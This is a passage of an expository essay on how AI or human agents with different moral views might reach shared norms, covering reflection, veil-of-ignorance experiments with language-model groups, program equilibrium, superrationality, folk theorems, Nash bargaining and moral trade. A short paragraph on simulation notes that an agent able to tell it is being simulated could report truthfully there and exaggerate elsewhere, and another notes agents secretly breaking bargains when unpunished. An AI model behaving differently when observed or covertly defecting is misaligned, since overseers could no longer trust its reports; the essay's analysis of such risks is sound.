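Even two classical utilitarians would have a lot to settle. They would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences, including many that nobody has ever had, contain the most of it, and which kinds of brain or computer produce those experiences most efficiently. Agents who are not both utilitarians would also have to agree on what makes a life go well, whether anything besides welfare matters and how to trade one good against another.

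Agents can also differ in how they reflect. Each has to decide how much weight to give its first intuitions relative to simplicity, and how far it is willing to move from where it began. These choices resemble the weights for faithfulness and systematicity in the formal model. Beisbart and colleagues set those weights by hand and leave open whether the method requires particular values or lets each agent choose its own.

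One reply is that humans share enough psychology to settle these questions the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse think shared preferences are far too imprecise for this, and compare such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

A better reply is that most agents don't need to reach exactly the same principles. MacAskill and Moorhouse set a demanding standard because they have argued elsewhere that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value possible. On that assumption, a small moral difference can lead one person to regard another's ideal future as mostly wasted. Small differences matter less in decisions about a budget. If reflection brought A to a weight of 1.4 and B to 1.5, A would switch from P to Q at a probability of about 0.38 and B at about 0.33. They would vote differently only between those two probabilities, about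 5% of the full range. Groups that remain further apart might also trade with each other, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more likely route to a very good future than convergence.

### Reflecting from each other's starting point

A and B could learn about their disagreement by having copies of themselves reflect separately. A could start some copies from its weight of 1 and others from B's weight of 2, and show all the copies the same cases in different orders. B could do the same, in case A's copies all drift towards a view that A's training favours.

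If nearly all the copies settled near the same weight, A and B would have some reason to think that further reflection would end their disagreement. If each copy stayed near its starting weight of 1 or 2, more reflection of the same kind would probably not help. If the results depended mostly on the order of the cases, A would have little reason to prefer its own conclusion to those its copies had reached by equally good reasoning.

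## Simulation and repeated games

Besides their own reflection, agents can simulate what effects a norm would have, how a situation looks from someone else's position, or what another agent is about to decide. Game theorists add that agents who interact repeatedly may settle into norms without arguing about them.

### What a norm would bring about

Suppose A and B want a rule for many future budgets. A proposes funding Q whenever its chance of working is above 2/3, and B proposes funding it above 1/6. They simulate thousands of budgets in which that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For a budget of 100 units, the average results are:

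| Fund Q when its chance is above | Gain to the well off | Gain to the badly off | Total by A's count | Total by B's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 200 | 117 | 317 | 433 |
| 1/6 | 50 | 229 | 279 | 508 |

Both agents can accept every number in the table and still disagree about B's rule. Under that rule, the well off lose 150 units and the badly off gain about 112. A considers this a waste, while B considers the gain well worth the loss.

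A simulation could still change what they propose, for example by showing that the people running Q stop trying to improve it if it gets money almost regardless of its chance of success. That would give B a reason to propose a higher threshold, bringing the two proposals closer together without either agent changing its weight.

The forecast also has to be right, which is hard when a norm's effects depend on how people respond to it. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found language models unreliable as stand-ins for people. One of its tests was a public-goods game, in which players decide how much money to put into a shared pot. People's contributions usually fall over repeated rounds. Only one of twelve models reproduced this fall, although a simple formula for players who give when others give also did, with contributions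 dropping from 48% of their money to 7%. Agents that used such models to test a voluntary norm could badly misjudge how long real people would keep to it.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

Putting yourself in another person's place is an old test of fairness, and the Golden Rule is its best-known form. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi made the test more precise with an *impartial observer*, who ranks societies while assuming an equal chance of becoming any of their members. John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where people choose principles for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own class, talents or outlook on life. Even people who care only about themselves then have to consider everyone's interests, because they could turn out to be any member of the society.

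Harsanyi and Rawls nevertheless reached different principles. Harsanyi reasoned that a rational chooser maximises expected utility. With an equal chance of being each person, that means picking the society with the highest average utility. Rawls denied that the choosers have any basis for assigning probabilities. He also argued that their choice binds them for life and that some outcomes, such as slavery, would be intolerable. He concluded that they would choose cautiously and make the worst-off group as well off as possible, which he called the *difference principle*.

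Harsanyi objected that nobody could live by such a cautious rule. Someone who always guarded against the worst outcome would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash. Rawls replied that he meant the rule for a society's basic institutions, not for everyday choices.

We can apply both approaches crudely to the budget. Suppose half the population is well off and half is badly off. Harsanyi's observer is equally likely to belong to either group, so it compares 3 with 1 + 3p and funds Q when p is above 2/3, as A does. Rawls's choosers look only at what the badly off receive. P gives the badly off nothing, and Q gives them 1 unit even if it fails, so the choosers fund Q whatever the value of p. B funds Q when p is above 1/6, so it agrees with neither approach.

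The veil therefore turns the moral disagreement into one about how cautious the choosers should be. It specifies what they know but not how cautious to be, and Harsanyi and Rawls each added their own assumption about that. The veil is also less useful for A and B than for people, because its purpose is to remove bias towards oneself and neither A nor B gains anything from either project.

### Groups behind a veil

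In *Choosing Justice*, the political scientists Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) argue that this impasse comes from the method, because one philosopher cannot imagine other people's values and experiences well enough to predict what a varied group would agree on. Habermas had made a similar criticism of Kant, but Frohlich and Oppenheimer ran laboratory experiments in which they asked real groups to choose.

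They report 98 experiments with students in Canada, the United States and Poland. In the basic design, five students studied four principles for distributing income:

- make the lowest income as high as possible;
- make the average income as high as possible;
- make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or floor;
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

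The students passed a test on the principles and tried them out for small sums of money. Each group then spent about 25 minutes on average discussing which one to adopt, and voted by secret ballot. If the vote was unanimous, the experimenters picked an income distribution that fitted the chosen principle and randomly assigned each student an income from it. If the group failed to agree, the experimenters picked the distribution at random too.

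Groups had little trouble agreeing unanimously. In the 83 experiments that required a unanimous decision, 76 groups reached one. The seven that failed were all in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly stopped the discussion after five minutes.

Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, one chose Rawls's, ten chose the highest average, and most of the rest chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. This last principle was the most popular at all four universities, despite the political differences between communist Poland and the United States under Ronald Reagan. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also varied the design, for instance by raising the stakes, presenting the payoffs as losses, or removing every mention of justice from the instructions.

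The floor principle looks like a compromise because it lies between the two philosophers' principles. It is the same as maximising the average when the floor is zero, and it selects the same distribution as Rawls's principle when the floor is as high as the available distributions allow. Two students could therefore both vote for "a floor" while wanting very different societies. A group that chose this principle also had to set the level of the floor, and bargaining is more likely over the level than over the principle.

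But people can also actually believe in a middle position. Many people care about both poverty and prosperity, and they can vote for a principle that includes both without giving anything up. The secret ballot makes mere conformity less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a student who voted against the group risked a random distribution.

The students could also have had different reasons for the same vote. A cautious student might want the floor as insurance against being poor, while a prioritarian might want it for the sake of whoever ended up poor. Even a utilitarian could choose it, since an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. This makes the result weaker evidence against Harsanyi than it seems, because he wanted to maximise average utility, not average income. Most groups probably reached agreement on action when they voted for the principle, with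 some compromising over the amount.

### Language models behind the same veil

Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated the experiment with groups of language-model agents. The agents played university students, took turns to speak and had to agree unanimously. For comparison, Deck and colleagues used 34 of the human groups. They also varied the models and the language of the instructions that gave the agents their personas:

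| Groups | Highest floor | Highest average | Average with a floor | Average with a limited gap | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| AI, main experiment | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese models | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| US models | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Personas in English | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Personas in Mandarin | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| Personas in Spanish | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 |

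In the main experiment, the agents favoured the same principle as people did, and more of their groups reached agreement. The higher rate of agreement may mean little, because the seven human groups that failed to agree were probably the Polish groups that ran out of time. Among the groups that agreed, 85% of human groups and 97% of AI groups chose the floor, so the AI groups still varied less in their choices.

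Results varied with both the model and the language of the personas. Groups built on Chinese models chose Rawls's principle 14 times out of 33, compared with four times for US models. Groups with Spanish personas failed to agree almost four times as often as those with English ones. The researchers could change the result by translating a description of the same imaginary student, although a real student's native language might also affect what they think is fair.

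It is also unclear how the veil affects a language model. A student behind it has a reason to fear drawing a low income, but Deck and colleagues gave their agents only symbolic payoffs. The agents may have been predicting what a cautious student would say, or recalling the well-known result of the original experiment. After the discussion, their individual rankings moved closer to the group's decision than people's rankings did. This could reflect persuasion, but language models also gave way to each other in the debates about moral dilemmas without gaining new reasons.

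### Programs that read each other

Instead of imagining what it would be like to be B, A could try to predict what B will do. Game theorists usually study this with the *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose A and B each control a separate fund. Each can spend it on its own cause, for a gain of 1 by its own moral standard, or on the other's cause, for a gain of 3 by the other's standard. Spending on the other's cause counts as cooperating. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

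| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 more by defecting, and the same is true of B. If they choose separately and only once, both defect and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

The outcome can change if each agent submits a computer program that reads the other's program before choosing. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, points out that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He considers a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both agents submit this program, both get 3. If one agent submits a different program instead, the other's program defects and the agent that switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Programs form a *program equilibrium* when no agent can gain by changing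 only its own program.

This solution is fragile. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld notes that a single extra space in one program would make both defect. Two developers who coded the same idea slightly differently would fail to cooperate.

### A program that simulates its opponent

A more robust program would base its choice on what the other program does rather than how it is written. It could run the other program and copy its choice, but if both programs do this, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on forever.

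*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) stops this regress by adding chance. With a small probability ε, the paper's program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move.

Suppose both agents use this program with ε = 0.1. A's program cooperates immediately with 10% probability and otherwise simulates B's, which follows the same rule and may simulate A's in turn. The resulting chain has an average of (1 − ε)/ε, or nine, simulations, and only about one chain in 200 has more than 50. Every chain eventually reaches a program that cooperates without running a simulation. The program simulating it copies that choice, as does every program back up the chain, so both agents always cooperate.

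Now suppose B switches to a program that cooperates with some other probability, q. A's program then cooperates with probability r = ε + (1 − ε)q. From the table, B's expected payoff is 1 + 3r − q, because B gains 3 when A cooperates and gives up 1 when B itself does. Substituting for r gives:

1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q

As long as ε is below 2/3, B's expected payoff rises with q, so B does best by always cooperating. With ε = 0.1, a B that always defected would get 1.3 instead of 3. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives the same limit of 2/3. He also shows that his program cooperates with several others that instead search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. The agents' developers would therefore not need to agree on a method beforehand.

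This exchange gives neither agent a reason to change its moral view. A helps B's cause because B's program would otherwise stop helping A's. If A gained the power to secretly replace its program after B had committed to helping, A would do better by its own standard to defect for a payoff of 4, and the cooperation would end.

The program also has no test for whether an outcome is good, so someone has to decide in advance which outcome to aim for. If we swap "cooperate" and "defect" in its code, so that it defects with probability ε and otherwise copies its opponent, two copies will always defect.

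With three agents, each program has to simulate two others, so the simulations multiply. At ε = 0.1, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the tenth level alone would contain more than 350. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains why simulating one opponent at random does not always solve this. If A sees B defect in a simulation, B may only have been punishing C, and A would not know which of them to punish. The paper's solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which lets them coordinate how deep the simulations go. The paper also proves that without this shared sequence, simulation cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's method can.

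Simulation could help moral agents more with their factual disputes. When B reports a trial result that favours Q, A has reason to suspect exaggeration. If A can run B's program on invented results and see whether it reports them truthfully, A can trust B's real reports more. They could then pool evidence that distrust had made useless. This works only if B behaves the same way in the simulation as outside it. An agent that can tell when it is being simulated could report truthfully there and still exaggerate elsewhere.

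### Cooperating with agents one never meets

Some philosophers and computer scientists think similar reasoning could produce shared norms even among agents that cannot read each other's code or communicate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named this idea *superrationality* in 1983, though others had already made the basic argument.

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* adapts an example from Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter asking them to answer C or D. Anyone who answers C gives $2 to each of the other 19, and anyone who answers D gets $5. Everyone gets $38 if they all answer C, but only $5 if they all answer D. Whatever the others do, a person is $5 better off answering D. But the recipients also learn from the letter that they all think about such puzzles in similar ways. Someone who answers C should therefore expect more of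 the others to answer C too.

The better answer depends on how much your own choice changes the probability you give to the others answering C. Suppose answering C instead of D raises that probability by d for each of the 19 others. This adds 19 × $2 × d, or $38d, to your expected payoff and costs you $5, so C is better if d is more than about 0.13. The value of d is close to 1 if the others are exact copies of you, but it could be close to zero if they are strangers who merely like puzzles.

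Oesterheld applies this to a universe, or many universes, large enough to contain countless agents who reason as we do but have different values. For example, an agent who cares only about reducing suffering might live where little suffering is left. It can reduce suffering slightly more, for a gain of 1, or build a flourishing society that agents elsewhere would value at 100. Somewhere else, an agent who cares only about art may have to choose between creating slightly more art and greatly reducing suffering. If the two reason alike, each should take the other's values into account, because doing so is evidence that the other does the same.

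Oesterheld concludes that all such agents should act on the same weighted sum of everyone's values. They would then share a norm on an enormous scale without anyone having to win an argument about ethics. But each agent would follow the norm because it gains by its own standard, so if the art lover discovered that nobody else reasoned this way, it would go back to promoting art alone.

The argument assumes that the agents care what happens in places they can never reach, that each can work out what distant agents value, and that they treat their own choices as evidence about choices they cannot affect. Many decision theorists reject the last assumption. They argue that the other letters are already written or will be written regardless, so answering C only gives up $5.

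The argument's reliance on similarity is another weakness. The argument is easiest to accept for exact copies, but copies have the same values and so no moral disagreement to settle. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* notes that writers on superrationality have only informally discussed cooperation between agents that aren't exact copies. Oesterheld himself thinks the idea has few implications for agents on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide.

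Even agents who accepted all this would need to choose the weights. If they added A's and B's scores as they stand, they would fund Q when p is above 1/3. But B could equally well count the badly off once and the well off half. B's preferences would be the same, since they depend only on the ratio, but the agents would then fund Q only when p is above 5/12. They need a further rule for putting their scores on a common scale, and distant agents would have to arrive at the same rule without discussing it.

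### Norms for the whole cosmos

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that powerful beings probably exist somewhere. They might be alien civilisations, superintelligent machines, gods, or whoever is running a simulation in which we live. He calls them the "cosmic host" and suggests that they may already have norms for dealing with each other.

Bostrom gives two main ways such norms could arise. Advanced beings might come to want the same things, perhaps because good advice and the ability to redesign themselves lead every civilisation in the same direction. Or they might keep different values and coordinate, by meeting or by modelling each other's choices. The first could be agreement in principle, but the second sounds much more like compromise.

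He thinks that humans, and any superintelligence they build, would have reason to respect these norms. Some reasons are prudential, since the host may treat us according to how we behave, and others are moral. Morality might partly consist in such norms. Even if it does not, we may owe it to others to respect their norms, as a guest should usually follow the house rules. And if moral truth is independent of what anyone wants, beings who know far more than we do are more likely to have found it.

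The strength of this last reason depends on what explains the host's agreement. Bostrom mentions that machines that depart from their makers' intentions might all go wrong in the same way. If many civilisations had produced such machines, the machines' values could match across galaxies because of a common defect in how they arose, and that match would not be evidence of moral truth.

Power is also a problem, because Bostrom's list of conceivable ways to weigh the members' wishes includes giving more powerful civilisations more votes. He advises against insisting on the scheme that seems fairest to us if it conflicts with the cosmic order. A newcomer has reason to tolerate norms it finds odd, but not to help with cruelty. Margalit's objection to rotten compromises would apply to a cosmic norm as well.

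More practically, nobody knows whether these norms exist or what they require. Bostrom accepts that we may only be able to learn the host's moral opinions by thinking about morality ourselves. An agent that tried to work out what the host would want might therefore mostly reproduce its own views. He still recommends the exercise as a way to consider how a dispute would look to observers with a different history. He also suggests keeping options open until we know more.

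### Stable norms and justified norms

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly have a more ordinary reason to follow norms, which is that others can reward or punish them later. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma again and again, and after each round there is a probability δ of another. Each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Cooperation is worth 3 in every round. An agent that defects gets 4 once and 1 in each later round. Cooperating pays if:

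3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so δ must be at least 1/3.

This is the same limit as in the simulation case, because a game that continues with probability 1/3 stops with probability 2/3, the largest value of ε at which Oesterheld's programs still cooperated. His program in effect plays a repeated game in which each simulation is an earlier round.

Repetition supports many norms besides mutual cooperation. Game theorists have proved this in a family of results called *folk theorems*. Roughly, almost any pattern of play can be stable if the players care enough about future rounds and each gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In this game, that payoff is 1 per round.

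For example, suppose A always cooperates, while B cooperates only every other round. A averages 1.5 per round and B averages 3.5. If either departs from this pattern, the other defects from then on and both get 1 per round. Given enough future rounds, A does better by accepting the pattern than by departing from it. The same pattern with the roles reversed is just as stable, and so is a norm where both always defect. Tennenholtz proves a similar theorem for programs, so letting agents read each other's code doesn't remove the problem.

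The stability of a norm therefore shows only that nobody can gain by departing from it alone. Each player must at least do better than its guaranteed minimum, as it should under a fair norm, but that minimum depends on how much harm the others can do. If one side can beat the other, a norm under which the weaker side works to avoid beatings can be stable. The theorems also count only the players' payoffs, so if A and B settle into a comfortable pattern of dividing the budget, it may be stable even if it is terrible for the badly off, who are not players.

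The pattern of play can depend on the players as well as the game. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* reports that people cooperated in roughly 20% to 50% of cases across studies of the prisoner's dilemma. Each of the twelve language models either cooperated much more often than that or never cooperated.

### Learning agents with different moral rewards

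Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi tested what happens when players have different moral standards. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), pairs of simple software agents learned by trial and error to play repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. A selfish agent's reward was its own payoff, while other agents had rewards based on moral theories. A utilitarian agent's reward was the two players' total payoff. An agent that valued equality got a larger reward when the two payoffs were closer. A norm-following agent lost points if it defected against a partner that had just cooperated.

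With the payoffs used above, the utilitarian agent should always cooperate, since cooperating raises the total by 2 whatever the other player does. A selfish partner can exploit this. The equality agent values mutual defection as much as mutual cooperation, because payoffs of 1 and 1 are as equal as 3 and 3. The norm-following agent has no objection to defecting against a defector. These agents can all end up cooperating with each other, but other outcomes are also possible.

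Their agreement might not carry over to a new game. Suppose the payoff for exploiting a cooperator rose from 4 to 8, while the victim still got 0. The utilitarian agent would now prefer exploitation to mutual cooperation, because the total payoff would be 8 instead of 6, but the equality agent would not. If both had learned to cooperate in the original game, observing them there would not reveal this difference.

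In a 2024 study of larger populations, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, the same researchers found that some kinds of moral agent could steer selfish agents towards cooperation. The selfish agents learned that cooperating earned them more reward. They weren't morally persuaded, because the researchers had fixed what each agent was rewarded for at the start.

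### Arbitrary conventions

Agents can develop a norm even when they have no reason to prefer its content. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli showed this with language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). They repeatedly paired agents at random and asked each to pick a name, such as a letter of the alphabet, from a shared list. A pair gained points if they picked the same name and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters and didn't know it belonged to a larger group. Populations of 24 or more agents still settled on a single name.

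The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the basic result seems fairly general because ten of the twelve models in the 2026 benchmark also formed conventions.

Two further findings matter more for moral norms. First, some populations came to favour particular names through their interactions, even though individual agents showed no preference when tested alone. Second, a committed minority that always used a different name could, once it was large enough, bring the whole population over to it, even if that name was no better.

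A convention can be worth following even if it is arbitrary. Once everybody drives on the left, a newcomer has a good reason to do so too. A and B might likewise adopt a weight of 1.5 because most other agents use it, so that they wouldn't have to negotiate with each new agent they met. But they would have had the same reason to adopt 1.2 if most agents had happened to use that instead.

Because the agents are software, researchers can rerun a population's history to check how much of its norm is accidental. They could start a hundred populations with different mixtures of moral views, reward agents for agreeing on how much the badly off should count, and see where each population settles. If the answers varied widely, no single population's norm would deserve much trust as a guide to what is right. If the answers were all close to 1.5, accident would be a poor explanation, but researchers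 would still have to rule out a collective bias like the one in the naming game. To test for one, they could repeat the experiment with meaningless labels in place of the numbers. If the populations still favoured the label that had replaced 1.5, their agreement would have had nothing to do with the badly off.

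## Bargaining and moral trade

A and B could also bargain over how to divide the budget, without either changing its mind about the badly off. Each needs to know only what the other wants and what will happen if they fail to agree.

### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the American mathematician John Nash proposed a general solution to bargains between two rational parties. He described a bargain by the outcomes the parties could agree on, with a score for each party, and by the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if negotiations fail. He then listed four conditions, or axioms, that a solution should meet:

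- **Efficiency:** no other available outcome is better for one party without being worse for the other.
- **Symmetry:** if the parties are in interchangeable positions, they gain equally.
- **Independence of scale:** multiplying all of one party's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, makes no difference to the outcome.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if the parties would choose an outcome from a large set, they would still choose it after losing some of the options they had rejected.

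Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. It selects the outcome with the largest product of the two parties' gains, where each party's gain is its score for that outcome minus its score at the disagreement point.

The proof is short if the parties can also choose between outcomes by lottery. We can rescale the scores so that each party gets 0 from disagreement and 1 from the outcome with the largest product. No available outcome then gives the parties more than 2 in total. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small chance and otherwise kept the largest-product outcome would have an even larger product, which is impossible. If the parties could choose any pair of gains adding up to 2 or less, efficiency and symmetry would require them to take 1 each. The real set of outcomes is smaller but still includes 1 each, so by the fourth condition they choose it.

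Nash's rule does not depend on the scale each agent uses for its scores, so it avoids the problem that arose when A and B added theirs. It gives the same answer whether B counts the badly off double or the well off half.

Suppose that p is 0.5 and that x of the 100 units go to Q. A's score is then 300 − 0.5x, and B's is 300 + 2x. If A and B lose the money when they fail to agree, both score zero at the disagreement point, so Nash's rule maximizes (300 − 0.5x)(300 + 2x). This product is 90,000 if Q gets nothing, 110,000 if the budget is split evenly and 125,000 if Q gets everything. Nash's rule gives Q the whole budget, as B wants, because moving it all from P to Q lowers A's score by a sixth but raises B's by two-thirds.

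If each agent instead spends half the money when they fail to agree, A starts from 275 and B from 400. A will accept at most 50 units going to Q and B will insist on at least 50, so no division is better for both than the even split.

Between these cases, the answer depends on how much of the budget a failure would destroy:

| If A and B fail to agree | Units for Q under Nash's rule |
|---|---|
| They lose the whole budget | 100 |
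| They lose 20% and split the rest evenly | 85 |
| They lose 10% and split the rest evenly | 67.5 |
| They split the whole budget evenly | 50 |

The moral views are the same in every row. An observer who saw A accept 85 units for Q one year and 50 the next might think that A now cared less about the badly off, even though only the consequences of failure had changed.

The choice of procedure also matters. Many critics reject Nash's fourth condition because options that nobody chooses may still affect what each side can reasonably expect. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced it with the condition that improving a party's options should never leave that party worse off. Their rule gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could gain. If the parties lose the money when they fail to agree, A can gain at most 300 and B at most 500, and sending about 71 units to Q gives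 each party 88% of its maximum.

Another procedure is to rescale each agent's scores to run from 0 for its worst division to 1 for its best, then choose the division with the highest total. A's rescaled score is 1 − x/100 and B's is x/100. These always add up to 1, so the procedure ranks every division equally.

### Moral trade

When A and B can each fund half the budget, they are stuck only because they have nothing else to exchange. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of Victoria, a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important, and neither has to accept the other's view.

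Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by a difference in moral views, and calls it pure when both parties think the result is morally better. Two charities swapping a car for a website would not be moral trade, because the swap is made possible by their different needs rather than different moral views.

People who are directly opposed can trade as well. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give the same amount to one for gun control. Since the donations would largely cancel out, both prefer to give the money to Oxfam. The deal can work even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the two donations as equivalent to a net $500 for their own side, so they should agree to give the combined $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as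 much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

A and B could make a similar deal. Suppose a policy would give the well off 220 units of welfare and cost the badly off 120. A counts this as a gain of 100, while B counts it as a loss of 20 and would normally block it. They could agree to adopt the policy and give extra money to Q in return:

| | A's score | B's score | Welfare of the well off | Welfare of the badly off |
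|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, no policy | 275 | 400 | 150 | 125 |
| Policy, all 100 units to Q | 350 | 480 | 220 | 130 |
| Policy, 65 units to Q | 367.5 | 410 | 325 | 42.5 |

Both agents prefer either deal to the even split. A still thinks the money would do more good in P, and B still thinks the policy is harmful.

The last row shows a problem with judging a trade only by the parties' own standards. The badly off lose about two-thirds of their welfare, yet B accepts because the well off gain enough to make up for it by B's count, and the people affected have no say. Ord concedes that a moral trade can make things worse by the standards of people outside it, or by the correct moral standard, if there is one. But he thinks moral trade would usually make things better if people of all views traded, because most moral views probably cluster near the truth.

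### Keeping a moral bargain

Trust is the main practical obstacle. Ord distinguishes trusting that the other party is keeping the deal from trusting that it wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. Victoria can ask for a yearly report on Paul's diet, but if he was about to give up meat regardless, she gains nothing from the deal, and even Paul may not know whether he would have. People may also create problems in order to be paid to stop. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to give it up.

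Agents that can inspect each other's code, as in program equilibrium, could more easily check whether a partner will keep a deal. It is harder to find out what the partner would have done without the deal, though running a copy of the partner that doesn't know about the offer might help.

The problem is worse for agents like A and B, who judge acts only by their consequences. Once the policy is in force, A would score 400 by secretly moving the money back to P, but only 350 by keeping the bargain. Ord points out that under most such theories, an agent should cheat when it can't be punished or lose its reputation. An agent that thinks breaking a promise is wrong in itself would be a safer partner.

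Markets for moral trade have had mixed success. Before the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched Ralph Nader supporters in swing states with supporters of the Democratic candidate in safe states, so that they could swap votes. Several sites closed for fear of prosecution, although a federal appeals court later ruled in favour of such swaps. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to match donations meant for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. It closed before making any matches, probably because of unresolved questions about election law.

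### Merged goals

Two agents, A and B, that expected to bargain often could build a third, C, to decide for both of them. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that C's utility must be a weighted sum of A's and B's if all three maximise expected utility with the same probabilities and C is indifferent between two options whenever both A and B are.

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. If C gives a share s of the weight to A's score and the rest to B's, it counts the badly off 2 − s times. At p = 0.5, it sends everything to Q unless s is above 0.8. With s = 0.5, C would count the badly off 1.5 times in private and in every new case, so it would look like an agent with a settled moral view, even though neither of the agents that built it thinks 1.5 is correct.

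If A and B assign different probabilities, fixed weights can leave both worse off than necessary. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27.

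No fixed weights produce this policy reliably. If Alice's weight were more than two-thirds, the robot would give her the cake whatever its colour. If it were less than one-third, the robot would give the cake to Bob, and in between it would cut the cake in half. To follow the policy they both prefer in advance, the robot has to settle a bet between them.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) also derives the general rule. The merged agent must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an act serves that party, and it must give more weight over time to the party that better predicts what the agent observes.

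This has a strange result in the budget case. Suppose A and B have heard each other's reasons, but A still gives Q an 80% chance of working and B gives it 20%. C starts by weighting their standards equally. If Q works, A gave that outcome four times the probability B did, so C gives A's standard four times the weight of B's and counts the badly off only 1.2 times. If Q fails, the weights are reversed and C counts them 1.8 times. Whether Q works is not evidence about how much the badly off should count, but it determines how much C counts them. Critch suggests that to an agent like this, the change might feel like answering a moral question by observing the world.

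Critch also notes that the result doesn't settle the starting weights. An efficient policy could ignore one party completely, so the parties still have to negotiate the weights, considering what each could get without a deal. Critch adds that the result doesn't address the reasons they would have to exaggerate how well they could do alone and to misreport their beliefs.

### The moral parliament

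A single agent faces a related problem if it is unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose B's arguments persuade A that weights of 1 and 2 are equally likely to be correct. A can't choose the more probable theory, because the two are equally probable. It could instead *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, which means multiplying each theory's score for an act by that theory's probability, adding the results, and choosing the act with the highest total. This requires a common scale for comparing how much is at stake according to different theories, and many philosophers doubt that one exists.

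Bostrom (2009) proposed a model, developed with Toby Ord, in which each moral theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Someone who gave egoism a 90% chance and utilitarianism 10% might live mostly for themselves but give some money to a cause that utilitarians consider vital, because the utilitarian delegates would give way on everything else to get that donation. Bostrom admitted that the model was underspecified.

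*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) makes the idea of a moral parliament more definite by using proportional chances voting, where an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. A small group of delegates then always has some influence to trade, whereas under majority rule the delegates for a theory with 51% of the seats could ignore everyone else.

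Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, used a version of Nash's bargaining solution instead of voting, giving more probable theories more bargaining power. Nash's solution doesn't depend on the scale each theory uses to measure value, so it avoids comparing stakes between theories directly. This is also a limitation when an agent has only two options, because the solution can't account for a choice being trivial under one theory and catastrophic under the other.

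When a bargain covers more issues, the rule can take into account which of them matters most to each theory. Suppose A's two theories bargain over the budget and the policy from the earlier example, and each controls half the money and can block the policy. Separate bargains produce an even split and no policy, but a single bargain over both can produce the deal that scores 350 and 480. An agent therefore has to decide how many of its choices to include in one bargain. Including every choice it will ever face would be far too complicated.

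It isn't clear that bargaining is better than averaging. The published version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* concludes that the bargaining model does much of what people had hoped for, but that averaging can too if theories are put on one scale in a suitable way, and it leaves open which is better. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a version of bargaining that divides the agent's resources among its theories in proportion to their probability, so that each can spend its share or trade with the others.

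### Morality as a bargain

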